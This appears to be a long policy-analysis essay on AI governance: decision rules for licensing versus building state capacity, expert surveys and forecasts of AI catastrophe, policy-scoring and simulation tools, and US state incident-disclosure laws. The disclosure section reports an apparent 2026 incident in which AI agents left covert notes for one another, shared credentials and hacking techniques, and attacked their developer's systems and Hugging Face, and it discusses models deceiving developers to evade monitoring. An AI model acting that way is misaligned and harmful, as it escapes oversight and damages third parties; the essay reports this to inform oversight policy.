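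Option value also explains why they oppose broad preemption. Congress enacted only 27 laws in 2023, so a federal ban on state AI laws would be hard to reverse, and Congress might not replace the state laws with federal ones. They want Congress to decide how to address a problem first, and then override only the state laws that conflict with its approach.

### A choice under three futures

Suppose a legislator must choose between strictly licensing frontier models, building government capacity, and doing nothing. The first number in each cell below is an invented payoff that counts safety and economic costs. Licensing does best if dangerous AI arrives soon. It does slight harm if the danger comes later, when the early rules no longer fit, and considerable harm if the risk is small.

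The number in parentheses is the regret, which is how far the payoff falls short of the best available in that future. If dangerous AI arrives soon, for example, licensing yields 8 and capacity yields 4, so choosing capacity has a regret of 4.

| Policy | Dangerous AI soon | Dangerous AI later | Risk small | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict licensing | 8 (0) | −1 (4) | −6 (6) | 6 |
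| Building capacity | 4 (4) | 3 (0) | −1 (1) | 4 |
| Doing nothing | 0 (8) | 0 (3) | 0 (0) | 8 |

The minimax regret rule selects the policy whose largest possible regret is smallest, which here is building capacity. The rule doesn't use probabilities, so it appeals to people who distrust AI forecasts.

Someone willing to use a forecast can calculate expected values instead. With probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for the three futures, licensing has an expected value of 0.7 × 8 − 0.2 × 1 − 0.1 × 6 = 4.8, and capacity has 0.7 × 4 + 0.2 × 3 − 0.1 × 1 = 3.3. Licensing is now the better choice, although none of the payoffs have changed.

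Two legislators who agree on every payoff and on the decision rule could still vote differently because their forecasts differ. If the probabilities of the two less urgent futures stay in the same two-to-one ratio, licensing has the higher expected value only when the chance of dangerous AI soon is above 52%. If an intelligence explosion before 2029 counts as "dangerous AI soon", Kokotajlo's forecast is near or above 52%, while Erdil's is around 20%. At 20%, capacity has an expected value of about 2.1 and licensing about −0.5.

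Minimax regret has its own weakness, because its choice between two policies can depend on whether the legislator considers a third that the rule rejects. Suppose the legislator adds a complete ban on frontier development, with payoffs of 14, −3 and −12. The ban's largest regret is 12, so the rule rejects it. But the ban raises the best payoff if danger comes soon to 14, which increases capacity's largest regret from 4 to 10. Licensing's stays at 6, so the rule now picks licensing instead of capacity.

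### Objections to preparing first

A government may build the capacity to regulate and then never use it. Suppose building capacity lowers the payoff by 1 in every future, and if danger comes soon, using it in time brings the same benefit of 8 as early licensing. The table's payoff of 4 then implies a 62.5% chance that the government acts in time, since 0.625 × 8 − 1 = 4. If the chance is only 25%, the payoff falls to 1 and the regret rises to 7, so licensing becomes the minimax-regret choice if we exclude the ban. Capacity remains that choice only if the chance of timely use is above 37.5%.

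Winter and Bullock accept that preparation may stop being enough, but they don't say how to recognize when it has. Their most useful answer is the if-then commitment, a rule that legislators pass in advance and that takes effect only if a specified event occurs. IFP's thresholds are a similar idea. Passing the rule in advance reduces the risk that officials hesitate, but legislators still have to agree on the trigger. Companies that oppose strict rules would have good reason to oppose a trigger they expected to reach.

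Delay has drawbacks even if the government eventually acts, because each year without limits gives companies time to build more powerful systems, and strict rules take time to pass and enforce. Winter and Bullock reply that early rules can be ineffective or counterproductive, and are hard to reverse. But while a bad licensing law may last for decades, a good one that isn't passed now may also remain unpassed for decades, as Freitas-Groff found for proposals that narrowly failed.

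A government could also misuse its new powers, so Winter and Bullock leave expanded emergency powers off their list. They cite the Department of War's dispute with Anthropic, in which they think the government appeared to punish the company for its position in a contract negotiation. They want elected officials to oversee regulators, and they want government agencies to use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders. They also argue that skill at evaluating models is much more useful to a government for protecting people than for threatening them.

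Marsh acknowledges that adding AI experts to the federal government could make bad regulation or a concentration of power more likely, but considers this a minor drawback. That seems right for testing staff, but less clearly right for detailed reports on companies' most powerful internal systems, which could help officials who wanted to take control of them. The Commerce Department's June order against two Anthropic models shows how far officials can stretch an existing power.

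Finally, the strategy suits the companies it would one day regulate. Winter and Bullock say that an earlier federal reporting proposal would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months. Companies subject to it didn't object to the basic idea, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both supported a larger role for CAISI. A critic could conclude that the measures are popular because they change very little.

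The essay doesn't answer this charge directly, but it rejects self-regulation because companies put shareholders first and a voluntary standard can't bind a company that refuses to follow it. Bullock (2026), writing separately, argues that companies have a selfish reason to want capable regulators, because a competent government can respond in a more targeted way if the public suddenly demands action. Industry support is therefore weak evidence that the measures are useless. A company's response to a binding trigger would be more informative than its support for a larger testing budget.

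### Restrict now, or satisfy several worldviews

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) want strict limits much sooner. MIRI is a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with anything like present methods to cause human extinction. The researchers' proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would delay superintelligence, potentially for decades, until people could build it safely. They acknowledge that the delay would sacrifice beneficial AI capabilities and the American lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and create some new openings for authoritarian rule. They accept these drawbacks because they think racing ahead is more dangerous. In the regret example, they would put a very high probability on danger and a much lower value on preparation that left companies free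 to continue.

The AI Futures Project shares much of this fear but prefers a shorter delay. In *Introducing Plan A* on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, argues that moving too slowly is also risky because agreements break down. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years by Alexander's count. If an AI agreement collapsed after several decades, better chips and algorithms could make the renewed race faster than the original one. Plan A therefore aims to solve the main safety problems within a decade or two. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he would lean toward a shutdown if he were convinced that a deal could stay stable for decades.

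Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, disagree with both groups about the technology. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, with people remaining in control. They doubt that anyone can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe well enough to base policy on it. They prefer policies that people with different values could accept, and that would help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them prove wrong. They therefore favor resilience over attempts to restrict who can build powerful AI. If AI is a normal technology, they argue, such restrictions could make it less safe by concentrating it in a few companies.

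Their standard helps a legislator who needs votes from people with different expectations, but it is not neutral between those expectations. If MIRI is right, the policies that everyone can accept may leave most of the danger in place, because avoiding it requires sacrifices that would make no sense on Narayanan and Kapoor's view. But if MIRI is wrong, its proposal would make the world give up a great deal needlessly.

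Winter and Bullock argue that even supporters of a ban should back capacity-building, because they see no realistic chance of a ban becoming law soon. That makes sense if the milder measures gain allies and produce evidence that a later ban would need. But a reporting law passed after a frightening incident might make officials feel they had done enough, which would close Kingdon's policy window. A supporter of strict limits could reduce this danger by asking for a binding trigger in the same bill, though that would probably make the bill harder to pass.

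## What expert surveys, forecasts and scoring tools show

The payoffs and probabilities in the earlier examples were invented. A legislator making a real choice needs estimates of them, but nobody has data on how a law affects a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet. Researchers have therefore surveyed experts, collected forecasts and, more recently, built software that scores or simulates policies.

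### How likely experts think a catastrophe is

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing other people's. The study had 272 AI experts from 37 countries, who took part in up to three rounds between September and November 2025. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, from a list of 24. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show what they expected by 2030.

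They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", companies and governments continue their existing practices and add no further AI-specific safeguards. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they take practical, cost-effective steps to address the risks. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm to things like democracy and privacy.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | With pragmatic mitigations |
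| --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics (racing) | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 5–10% |

These figures are panel averages. The intervals show how much an average might change with a different panel of similar experts. They don't measure how widely the experts disagreed or how close the average is to the truth. The intervals for the mitigation scenario appear only in a chart.

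The 21.5% estimate for catastrophe within five years covers much more than long-run risk. A series of cyberattacks costing $100 billion would count, even if the world recovered fully. The rows also overlap, so adding them would count some catastrophes twice. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, partly because one tournament defined a catastrophe as at least 800 million deaths.

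The panel may also have been unusually worried. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do, and that concerned people may be more likely to answer a survey about AI risk. Of the 826 people they invited directly or through colleagues, 163 completed the survey. Other participants volunteered through a public form.

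### Why the fall in risk is not a policy's effect

The estimate for dangerous capabilities is 9.5 percentage points lower in the mitigation scenario. That is almost 200 times the cut in risk assumed for a disclosure law in the earlier worked example. Entering 9.5 points into the leverage formula for any single law would misuse the study, because the experts didn't assess one. Saeri and colleagues kept the scenario's description short to avoid imposing their own assumptions about future policy, so one expert may have pictured a licensing system while another pictured a few voluntary tests.

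Experts also gave both estimates in the same survey, knowing that the world in the second scenario was better managed. They would probably have given somewhat lower estimates for that scenario even without a clear idea of what would reduce the risk. The average severity estimate was lower in the second scenario for all 24 risks.

The differences between risks may be more informative. The estimate fell by more than half for racing and by about 40% for power centralization. Saeri and colleagues suggest that a risk may fall further because it is easier to reduce, work on it has already begun, or it started higher. Power centralization started higher than racing, so the starting point can't explain this difference. The experts may think ordinary policy works better against races than against concentrated power. But the groups that rated the two risks only partly overlapped, and the intervals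 are wide.

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the research team's summary, concludes that such large risks call for stronger controls, enforceable rules and, in some cases, international coordination. Someone who accepts the estimates has good reason to want more done, but the estimates don't show whether audits would help more than export controls. The experts didn't agree on a main danger either. Each chose up to three risks that concerned them most, and no more than 27% picked any one risk.

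### What experts think of particular measures

Earlier surveys asked about measures directly. In 2023 the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) asked 92 experts whether companies trying to build AGI should adopt each of 50 practices, and 51 replied. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues report in *New Survey* that on average 85% of respondents agreed with each practice, and that only 4.5% of all ratings were disagreements. All but one of the practices had majority support.

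The survey was useful evidence in 2023 that ideas such as outside audits had broad support among specialists. On average, company employees agreed with the practices more than academics did, so the support didn't come only from outsiders who would never have to carry them out. The survey is much less useful to a legislator who can fit only three of the 50 measures in a bill, because respondents could support every practice without giving anything up, and so most of them supported nearly everything.

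The ranking is also dated. Treating internal uses of a model like external releases ranked 45th out of 50. Companies' use of AI to speed up their own research has since become a central concern, and a rule that covers only released models might not apply to it.

Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked 76 experts about 27 measures that AI companies could take. The experts judged whether each one would effectively reduce four kinds of risk named in connection with the EU's AI Act: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, harmful bias, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. They also chose their preferred combinations of up to ten measures. Eight did well on both questions:

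| Measure | Experts who agreed it would work, across the four risks |
| --- | --- |
| Incident reports and sharing of security information | 70–91% |
| Risk assessments before release | 70–86% |
| Whistleblower protections | 66–75% |
| Outside assessment of a company's testing procedures | 63–83% |
| Outside audits of models before release | 62–87% |
| Risk committees and similar internal structures | 59–79% |
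| Limits set by a third party that trigger an immediate halt | 51–78% |
| Filtering of dangerous inputs and outputs | 51–84% |

The percentages show how many experts expected a measure to work, not how much risk it would remove. Suppose 90% of experts think incident reports would prevent one catastrophe in a hundred, 55% think an enforced halt would prevent one in three, and the rest in each case expect no effect. Incident reports would score much higher in the survey, but the halt's average expected benefit would be about 20 times larger (0.55 × 33% ≈ 18%, against 0.9 × 1% = 0.9%).

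Uuk and colleagues also asked experts to assume that the law would require each measure, companies would carry it out well, and competent regulators would oversee it. These assumptions remove the doubts about adoption and enforcement that make up much of the leverage formula. They had already limited the list to measures that had a plausible connection to reducing risk or that experts had recommended for similar problems, so high approval isn't very surprising. Only about 8% of the respondents worked in industry.

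Both surveys came before the incidents of 2026, and the new Delphi study doesn't update them because its questions were about risks, not measures. Saeri and colleagues suggest a further Delphi study on how effective and tractable particular mitigations are.

### Wanting a policy and expecting it

The two-round survey of European experts in 2024 shows that respondents can support a policy goal without ranking it highly. In written answers to Ojanen and colleagues, several experts stressed the importance of citizen participation in AI governance, but it came last when respondents ranked it against other priorities, such as evaluating advanced models and regulating computing power.

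The experts also rated how likely and how desirable several developments were, and the two ratings often differed widely. For example, 86% thought strong global institutions for governing AI by the end of the decade would be desirable, but only 28% thought them likely. Nearly half wanted governments to severely restrict ever-larger models for safety reasons within a few years, and nearly half thought this unlikely. By contrast, 81% expected AI to develop too fast for governments to keep up, which 86% considered undesirable.

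Ojanen and colleagues asked how likely each development was, but not how much anyone could change that likelihood. A development with a low probability may still be tractable. For example, global institutions may be unlikely because governments don't want them, in which case one more advocate achieves little, or because few people are working on a plausible design, in which case one more person working on it might achieve a lot.

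Rethink Priorities came closer to asking about leverage. In October and November 2022, it asked 229 people with knowledge of longtermist AI governance how they would feel about funding going to each of 53 intermediate goals, and 107 responded. It also asked for their overall plan for managing transformative AI, when they expected it to arrive, and how likely they thought an existential catastrophe was. Together, the answers could show whether people favored different goals because they had different plans or timelines.

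The survey results are not public. Rethink Priorities shares a summary with people who request access and expects them to follow its rules for sharing it. These restrictions may have encouraged respondents to be candid, but legislators and critics can't cite the findings in public debate. The answers are also old, since the survey ended around the time OpenAI released ChatGPT, before most current AI laws existed.

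### Conditional forecasts

A more direct way to estimate a policy's effect is to ask forecasters how likely a catastrophe is if the policy passes and how likely it is if it doesn't. In these conditional forecasts, the condition has to be specific enough for people to agree later on whether it happened. "Congress passes a law by the end of 2028 that requires frontier developers to report serious incidents" would work, but "governments make pragmatic efforts" is too vague.

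Even when both forecasts are accurate, the difference between them may not be the effect of the policy, because whatever leads a legislature to pass a law may also affect the risk. In the following invented example, an incident-reporting law cuts the risk by a tenth whether or not a serious AI accident has occurred, but Congress is much more likely to pass it after an accident.

| | Serious accident | No serious accident |
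| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of this situation | 30% | 70% |
| Chance that the law then passes | 80% | 20% |
| Later risk of catastrophe without the law | 10% | 2% |
| Later risk of catastrophe with the law | 9% | 1.8% |

The law passes in 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 38% of cases. The average risk is (0.24 × 9% + 0.14 × 1.8%) ÷ 0.38, or about 6.3%, when it passes, and (0.06 × 10% + 0.56 × 2%) ÷ 0.62, or about 2.8%, when it fails. A perfectly informed forecaster would therefore say that catastrophe is more than twice as likely if the law passes. But passing it in every case, instead of in none, would lower the average risk by 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44 percentage points. The forecasts make a helpful law look harmful because the law is more likely to pass after an accident, when the risk is already higher.

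The error can also make a law look more effective than it is. A government that passes a strong safety law may also hire better inspectors and negotiate with rivals. Forecasters would then expect less risk if the law passes, but the law itself might account for only a small part of the reduction.

Asking for separate forecasts with and without an accident would solve the problem in this example, but there may be dozens of such influences, and nobody can list them all. Another approach, which borrows the idea behind Freitas-Groff's study of close referendums, is to ask what would happen if the bill passed or failed by one vote.

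Conditional forecasts are also hard to check. The law either passes or fails, so one of the two forecasts can never be tested. The other can be tested only weakly, because a year without a catastrophe fits a forecast of 2% almost as well as one of 6%. Forecasters can build a better record on questions with quicker answers, such as whether a regulator will act on at least ten reports in the law's first two years, but someone still has to judge how much those actions would reduce the risk of catastrophe.

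### Scoring policies from their text

Scoring tools measure what a policy contains instead of making predictions. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that scores the text of an AI policy in five areas: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy. Each area has a weighted checklist. Under safety and security, testing counts for 25%, cybersecurity for 15% and whistleblower protection for 10%.

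The software splits the text into overlapping passages of 200 words. A language model converts each passage and each checklist item into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The software then measures how similar the passages are to each item and keeps the best match. The user gets a chart of the five scores, along with the passages they are based on.

Carvão and colleagues developed the checklists using 24 expert interviews and 91 model policies. The experts considered numerical weights too abstract to criticize, so the researchers set the weights partly from text analysis and partly by their own judgment. To check the results, they ran the tool on 883 other documents and compared a sample of its classifications with labels from a Georgetown University database. They also compared its scores with those from six commercial language models.

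These checks test only whether the tool identifies a policy's subject, and the results are mixed. The 20 policies the researchers chose as models of safety and security averaged slightly higher for national security (54.7 out of 100) than for safety (53.3). Carvão and colleagues attribute this to a real overlap between the subjects, since cybersecurity belongs to both. The tool may also separate the subjects poorly, and the researchers acknowledge that its underlying method can narrow the differences between scores.

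The tool also doesn't distinguish between requirements, restrictions and exemptions, so a bill that banned outside audits could score much like one that required them. According to the paper, the scores measure relevance and alignment, not effectiveness. A legislator could use the tool to find the safety provisions in a long bill, but a high safety score would not be a reason to vote for the bill.

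*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) scores the official policies of seven countries and the EU. Each score is tied to a particular provision, and the scoring covers both whether the policies address serious risks and whether the responsible institutions could carry them out. The scores are based on written policies and don't measure how well governments enforce them.

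The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) uses 22 indicators to assess how prepared 24 countries are for risks from advanced AI. Fewer than 30% of the countries had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The indicators help identify missing policies, but a gap isn't necessarily a good opportunity for policy action. For example, a country without frontier developers may lack a reporting system because it would have few incidents to report.

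### Simulating what a policy would do

Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, tried to simulate effects as well. They started with short stories, set about five years in the future, in which AI causes political manipulation, unemployment or media sensationalism. Members of the public suggested measures that might help, such as teaching digital literacy in schools. The 31 measures for political manipulation alone could be combined in more than two billion ways.

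To test a combination, a language model rewrites the stories as if those measures were in force. A model adjusted to match ratings from members of the public then scores how severe the harm is and how many people it affects, before and after the change. The combination's overall score is

α × (fall in perceived harm) − β × (cost) + γ × (public support)

where α, β and γ are weights that the user chooses. The researchers estimated the costs themselves, with moderate agreement, and the public rated each measure's priority. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines the best options found so far, searches for combinations with high scores.

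The results depend heavily on the weights. The search selects a few cheap and popular measures when the weights are equal, and many more when reducing harm has the most weight. Users can compare the results to see which measures are selected under several sets of priorities. But the measured benefit is how much less harmful a story seems after a language model has rewritten it, which may depend mainly on what the model has learned about how such stories usually go. Barnett and colleagues say the results measure perceived rather than actual reductions in harm, and present them as a starting point for deliberation.

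In *GPS-BENCH*, Le, Bui and colleagues (2026) compared language models' predictions with real events. They collected 1,233 AI laws, bills and other policy documents, along with records of lobbying, company filings and earlier political events. The models predicted whether a measure would pass, which of 34 kinds of organization it would affect, and whether it would help or harm them. The tests used measures from 2024 onward, and the main model's training data ended in 2021, so that data couldn't have included the outcomes.

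Le and colleagues count 558 AI-related bills in Congress since 2015, of which 14 became law, so predicting that every bill will fail is usually right. They therefore averaged the accuracy on measures that passed with the accuracy on measures that failed, so that always giving the same answer would score only 0.5. A model given only the bill scored 0.80, and adding earlier political events raised this to 0.89. But a simple rule based only on the measure's jurisdiction scored 0.86, so most of the model's apparent skill could come from some governments in the collection adopting measures much more often than others.

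Using one model to predict who would gain or lose for all the organizations together worked better than simulating each organization with a separate AI agent. The single model scored 0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The separate agents scored 0.65, which rose to 0.70 after three rounds of discussion among them. The agents also produced detailed offers and alliances, which might suggest useful questions to a legislator's staff but can make a simulation more convincing without making it more accurate.

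Newer models would probably do better, but testing them on past bills is harder because their training data may include the results. Le and colleagues have saved 68 predictions about pending measures to check after the current Congress ends in January 2027. Better predictions of passage and opposition would help estimate tractability, but they wouldn't show whether a law reduces long-run risk, since a rule can harm chipmakers without making the world safer.

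### Should researchers reason back from the goal instead?

Some critics think that surveying experts about which intermediate goals to pursue is the wrong method, because it pools guesses that few respondents have examined carefully. They would instead start from the outcome to avoid, work out what must happen to avoid it, look for what blocks each step, and invite others to criticize the reasoning. They think surveys are still useful for learning what others in the field believe, but not for discovering which goals are best.

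A serious weakness of pooling guesses is that averaging cancels out errors only if people make different ones, and AI policy experts often read the same papers and talk to each other. A survey also mostly ranks the options on its list. Schuett and colleagues received suggestions for 50 more practices, but nobody rated those. By contrast, writing a scenario can reveal a missing option, as it did with the AI Futures Project's crash program on verification.

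Reasoning back from a goal still involves guesses, possibly those of only one group. Marsh and IFP both thought carefully about later dangers but disagreed about chip export controls. A legislator who read only one of them wouldn't know how much specialists disagree, whereas a good survey would show it.

Researchers could combine these methods by surveying experts about each step in the reasoning. For an incident-reporting law, they could ask how likely a company is to notice a serious failure, report it honestly, and get a response from officials in time. Two experts who both think the law would do little might have different reasons. If most experts doubt that companies will report, the law's sponsor could raise the fines, but if they doubt that officials will respond, it would be better to fund more staff.

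## Disclosure rules and government capacity

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The incident shows how an incident-reporting law can fail at every step, from a company noticing a problem to the government acting on it.

### From an incident to a government decision

OpenAI staff later described the incident at a security conference, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the rival company Anthropic, summarized it in *Import AI 468*. An agent found that it could write files to Artifactory, a system for storing software, and left a note there for another agent. Agents were soon using Artifactory to share credentials and hacking techniques, and they overloaded it, causing an outage. OpenAI then revoked the credentials, deleted the messages and fixed the flaw. But the agents went on to attack OpenAI's infrastructure, and then Hugging Face.

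These agents were disruptive enough to attract attention. Quieter ones might have continued for longer, and a company can't report what it hasn't noticed.

The next step is a duty to report. California's SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), recognizes four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorized access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury
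- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Hacking another company's servers doesn't usually injure anyone, so the July incident doesn't fit the first three well. Lawyers could argue about whether it fits the fourth, but the company initially decides whether to file. IFP concludes that neither SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act would have required OpenAI to disclose the incident.

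The public learned of the break-in partly because it had an outside victim, Hugging Face, which disclosed it five days before OpenAI said that its models were involved. If the agents had attacked only OpenAI's own systems, no outside company would have had anything to disclose. Yet a model escaping control inside its developer's data center may be among the most important things for a government to know about.

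Employees can report risks that their company does not disclose. SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees who warn the state attorney general or a federal authority about a catastrophic risk. If such an employee shows in court that the warning contributed to a punishment such as dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the warning. A large developer must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on its response.

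These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains the company's servers and comes across the agents' message board might not qualify. California's general whistleblower law would still protect that engineer for reporting a violation, but the danger might not violate any law. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026) notes that most whistleblower protections have this limit, so employees may keep quiet about activities that are alarming but legal. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill from May 2025, would protect people who report AI security vulnerabilities and dangers to public safety as well as legal violations.

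Someone in government then has to understand the report. In California, reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, and in New York they go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The New York office made its first full-time hire only in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

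Inexperienced staff could easily miss important facts, because a report can be short. California requires the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Clark quotes the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who concluded from the public timeline that OpenAI had kept training the same model after the incident. If so, the model may have retained whatever it had learned about breaking in. A company could leave the continued training out of a California report and still comply, so an official would have to know to ask about it.

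Finally, officials need authority to act. None of the three state laws expressly lets them make a company change or withdraw a model because a report is alarming. They can pass the report on to others in government, and the attorney general can sue a company that breaks the disclosure rules. The proposed federal FRONTIER Act would allow emergency orders.

A hypothetical example shows how much the weakest steps matter. Suppose a company notices 70% of serious failures and reports 60% of those it notices. When the company doesn't report a failure it noticed, an employee does so 30% of the time, so the government learns of 72% of the failures the company notices (1 − 0.4 × 0.7). Officials understand half of the reports they get and act in time on 40% of those they understand. The government then responds in time to about 10% of serious failures (0.7 × 0.72 × 0.5 × 0.4).

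If larger fines lead companies to report 90% of what they notice, the total rises only to 13%. Better staff who understand 80% of reports would instead raise it to 16%, and stronger powers that double the chance of timely action would alone raise it to 20%. Better staff and stronger powers together would raise it to 32%.

### What the laws require

California, New York and Illinois have passed disclosure laws for frontier developers, and several federal bills would add national requirements. A dash in the table means IFP's account of the bill doesn't cover the point.

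| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | AI Incident Reporting Act (federal bill) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who is covered | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Same | Same | Frontier developers, above thresholds that a federal official could raise | – |
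| What they must publish | A safety framework, and a report on each new model | Same | Same, plus audit findings | A safety framework | – |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; same 24-hour rule | 72 hours; same 24-hour rule | 72 hours | – |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Same as New York | – | – |
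| Outside audits | Not required | Not required | Yearly from 2028 | Required | – |
| Models used only inside the company | Framework must cover them; confidential risk summaries, normally every three months | Same | Same | Framework must cover the decision to use them; confidential risk reports | Covered, including models that can greatly speed up AI research |
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | In force from January 1, 2027 | In force from January 1, 2027, with some duties from 2028 | In committee when last reported in September | Introduced in June 2026, not enacted |

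The New York column follows the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Most of the Illinois details come from the version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that one chamber passed before the bill was final. The dates come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

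A safety framework is a company's account of how it identifies and manages catastrophic risks. Many companies already had one, but California can now fine a large developer that fails to follow its own. The company still decides what to promise, and it can weaken the framework later as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

This limits how far a disclosure law can reduce risk. Suppose a company's framework says it will not use a model internally until outside testers have examined it. If the company skips the tests, the attorney general can sue, but there is no violation if the company never promised tests or drops the promise first. A bill before the New York State Senate (2026) would address this by having the new state office set minimum standards for frameworks. Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the bill in May, and it went to committee.

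The fines are also small. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that can be fined, and much less for the leading developers. Well-funded companies with little revenue have to report incidents too, but in all three states the fines for failing to report apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A new company could therefore train one of the world's most capable models and face no such fine for hiding an accident.

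New York and Illinois improved on California in some respects. Their 72-hour deadline starts once a company knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has happened, which makes it harder to delay reporting by leaving an internal investigation open. Both states also charge large developers for the cost of administering their laws, so the offices that administer them should depend less on each year's budget.

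### Auditing companies' promises

Illinois tries to keep outside auditors independent of the companies they audit. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the company can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking. The company then publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

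An audit could catch some failures that a company would not report. If a framework promises that staff will review a model's actions during internal use, an auditor can ask for the records. The auditor also has to assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior people responsible have real power. This should make it harder for a company to publish a framework and then ignore it.

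But the auditor judges whether a company complies with the law, not whether its model is safe, so a company with weak promises could pass every year. The state also learns less than the auditor, because the version passed by one chamber lets the company redact the copy officials receive. Illinois would get more from these audits if it also set minimum standards for frameworks, like those in the New York bill, and let officials read the full reports.

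The requirement could also be copied elsewhere, as earlier parts of these laws have been. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that New York aligned key definitions with California's before the governor signed the final version in March. The Illinois definitions of a catastrophic risk and a critical safety incident match almost word for word. Such similar wording is much better evidence of copying than similar compute thresholds are. The states have also copied one another's gaps, including a definition of an incident that probably leaves out the July break-in.

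### What SB 53 has changed so far

SB 53 has been in force for almost a year, but there is little public evidence about compliance. IFP reports that several companies have issued frameworks to comply with state laws, though this doesn't tell us whether the companies follow them or how much the law changed. California's legislature noted in the act that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily. For those companies, the law's main effect may be to stop them from quietly abandoning the practice when competition gets tougher.

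Incident reports are confidential and exempt from public records requests. California's first anonymized summary is due from January 1, 2027, New York's a year later, and Illinois's by the start of 2029. These summaries may be hard to interpret. If California counts no incidents in 2026, companies may have had none, failed to notice them, decided that they didn't qualify, or illegally failed to report them.

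Critics could reasonably call disclosure rules paperwork without effect. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) compared the act, SB 53, with ten principles for governing AI and found only partial or vague alignment. It questions whether rules centered on disclosure are enough for catastrophic risk. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* describes a more hopeful view, in which California starts with structured transparency and uses the evidence to design later regulation.

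Events offer some support for the hopeful view, though the reports themselves do not yet. The July disclosures stirred members of Congress, which shows that information can move politicians. But no state law appears to have required the companies to make those disclosures, so they don't show that SB 53 produces such information. The law's clearest effect so far is on other legislatures. Illinois added audits to the structure California had built, and the New York minimum-standards bill would add substantive requirements to it.

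To judge whether the laws work, legislators could ask the state to publish how many reports it received, how many led to follow-up questions, and how many led a company to change something. These counts wouldn't reveal company secrets. If officials received twenty reports and asked no questions, the problem would probably be staffing. If they asked many questions but no company changed anything, that would suggest they lacked authority.

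### Why information about automated AI research matters

Researchers are particularly interested in how far companies are automating their own research. In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University, held a workshop on this with AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts. In their report on the workshop, Toner and colleagues describe two ways this automation could increase risk. People would understand less about how each new system was made, and they would have less time to respond before a more capable one arrived.

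This could also happen largely out of sight. Companies often use new models for research before releasing them, and a company whose progress is accelerating might have reason to keep its best model to itself. Outsiders can test a released model, but for an internal one they depend almost entirely on what the company tells them. A disclosure rule therefore makes more difference for internal models than for released ones. It could also warn governments while they still had time to use some of their other policies.

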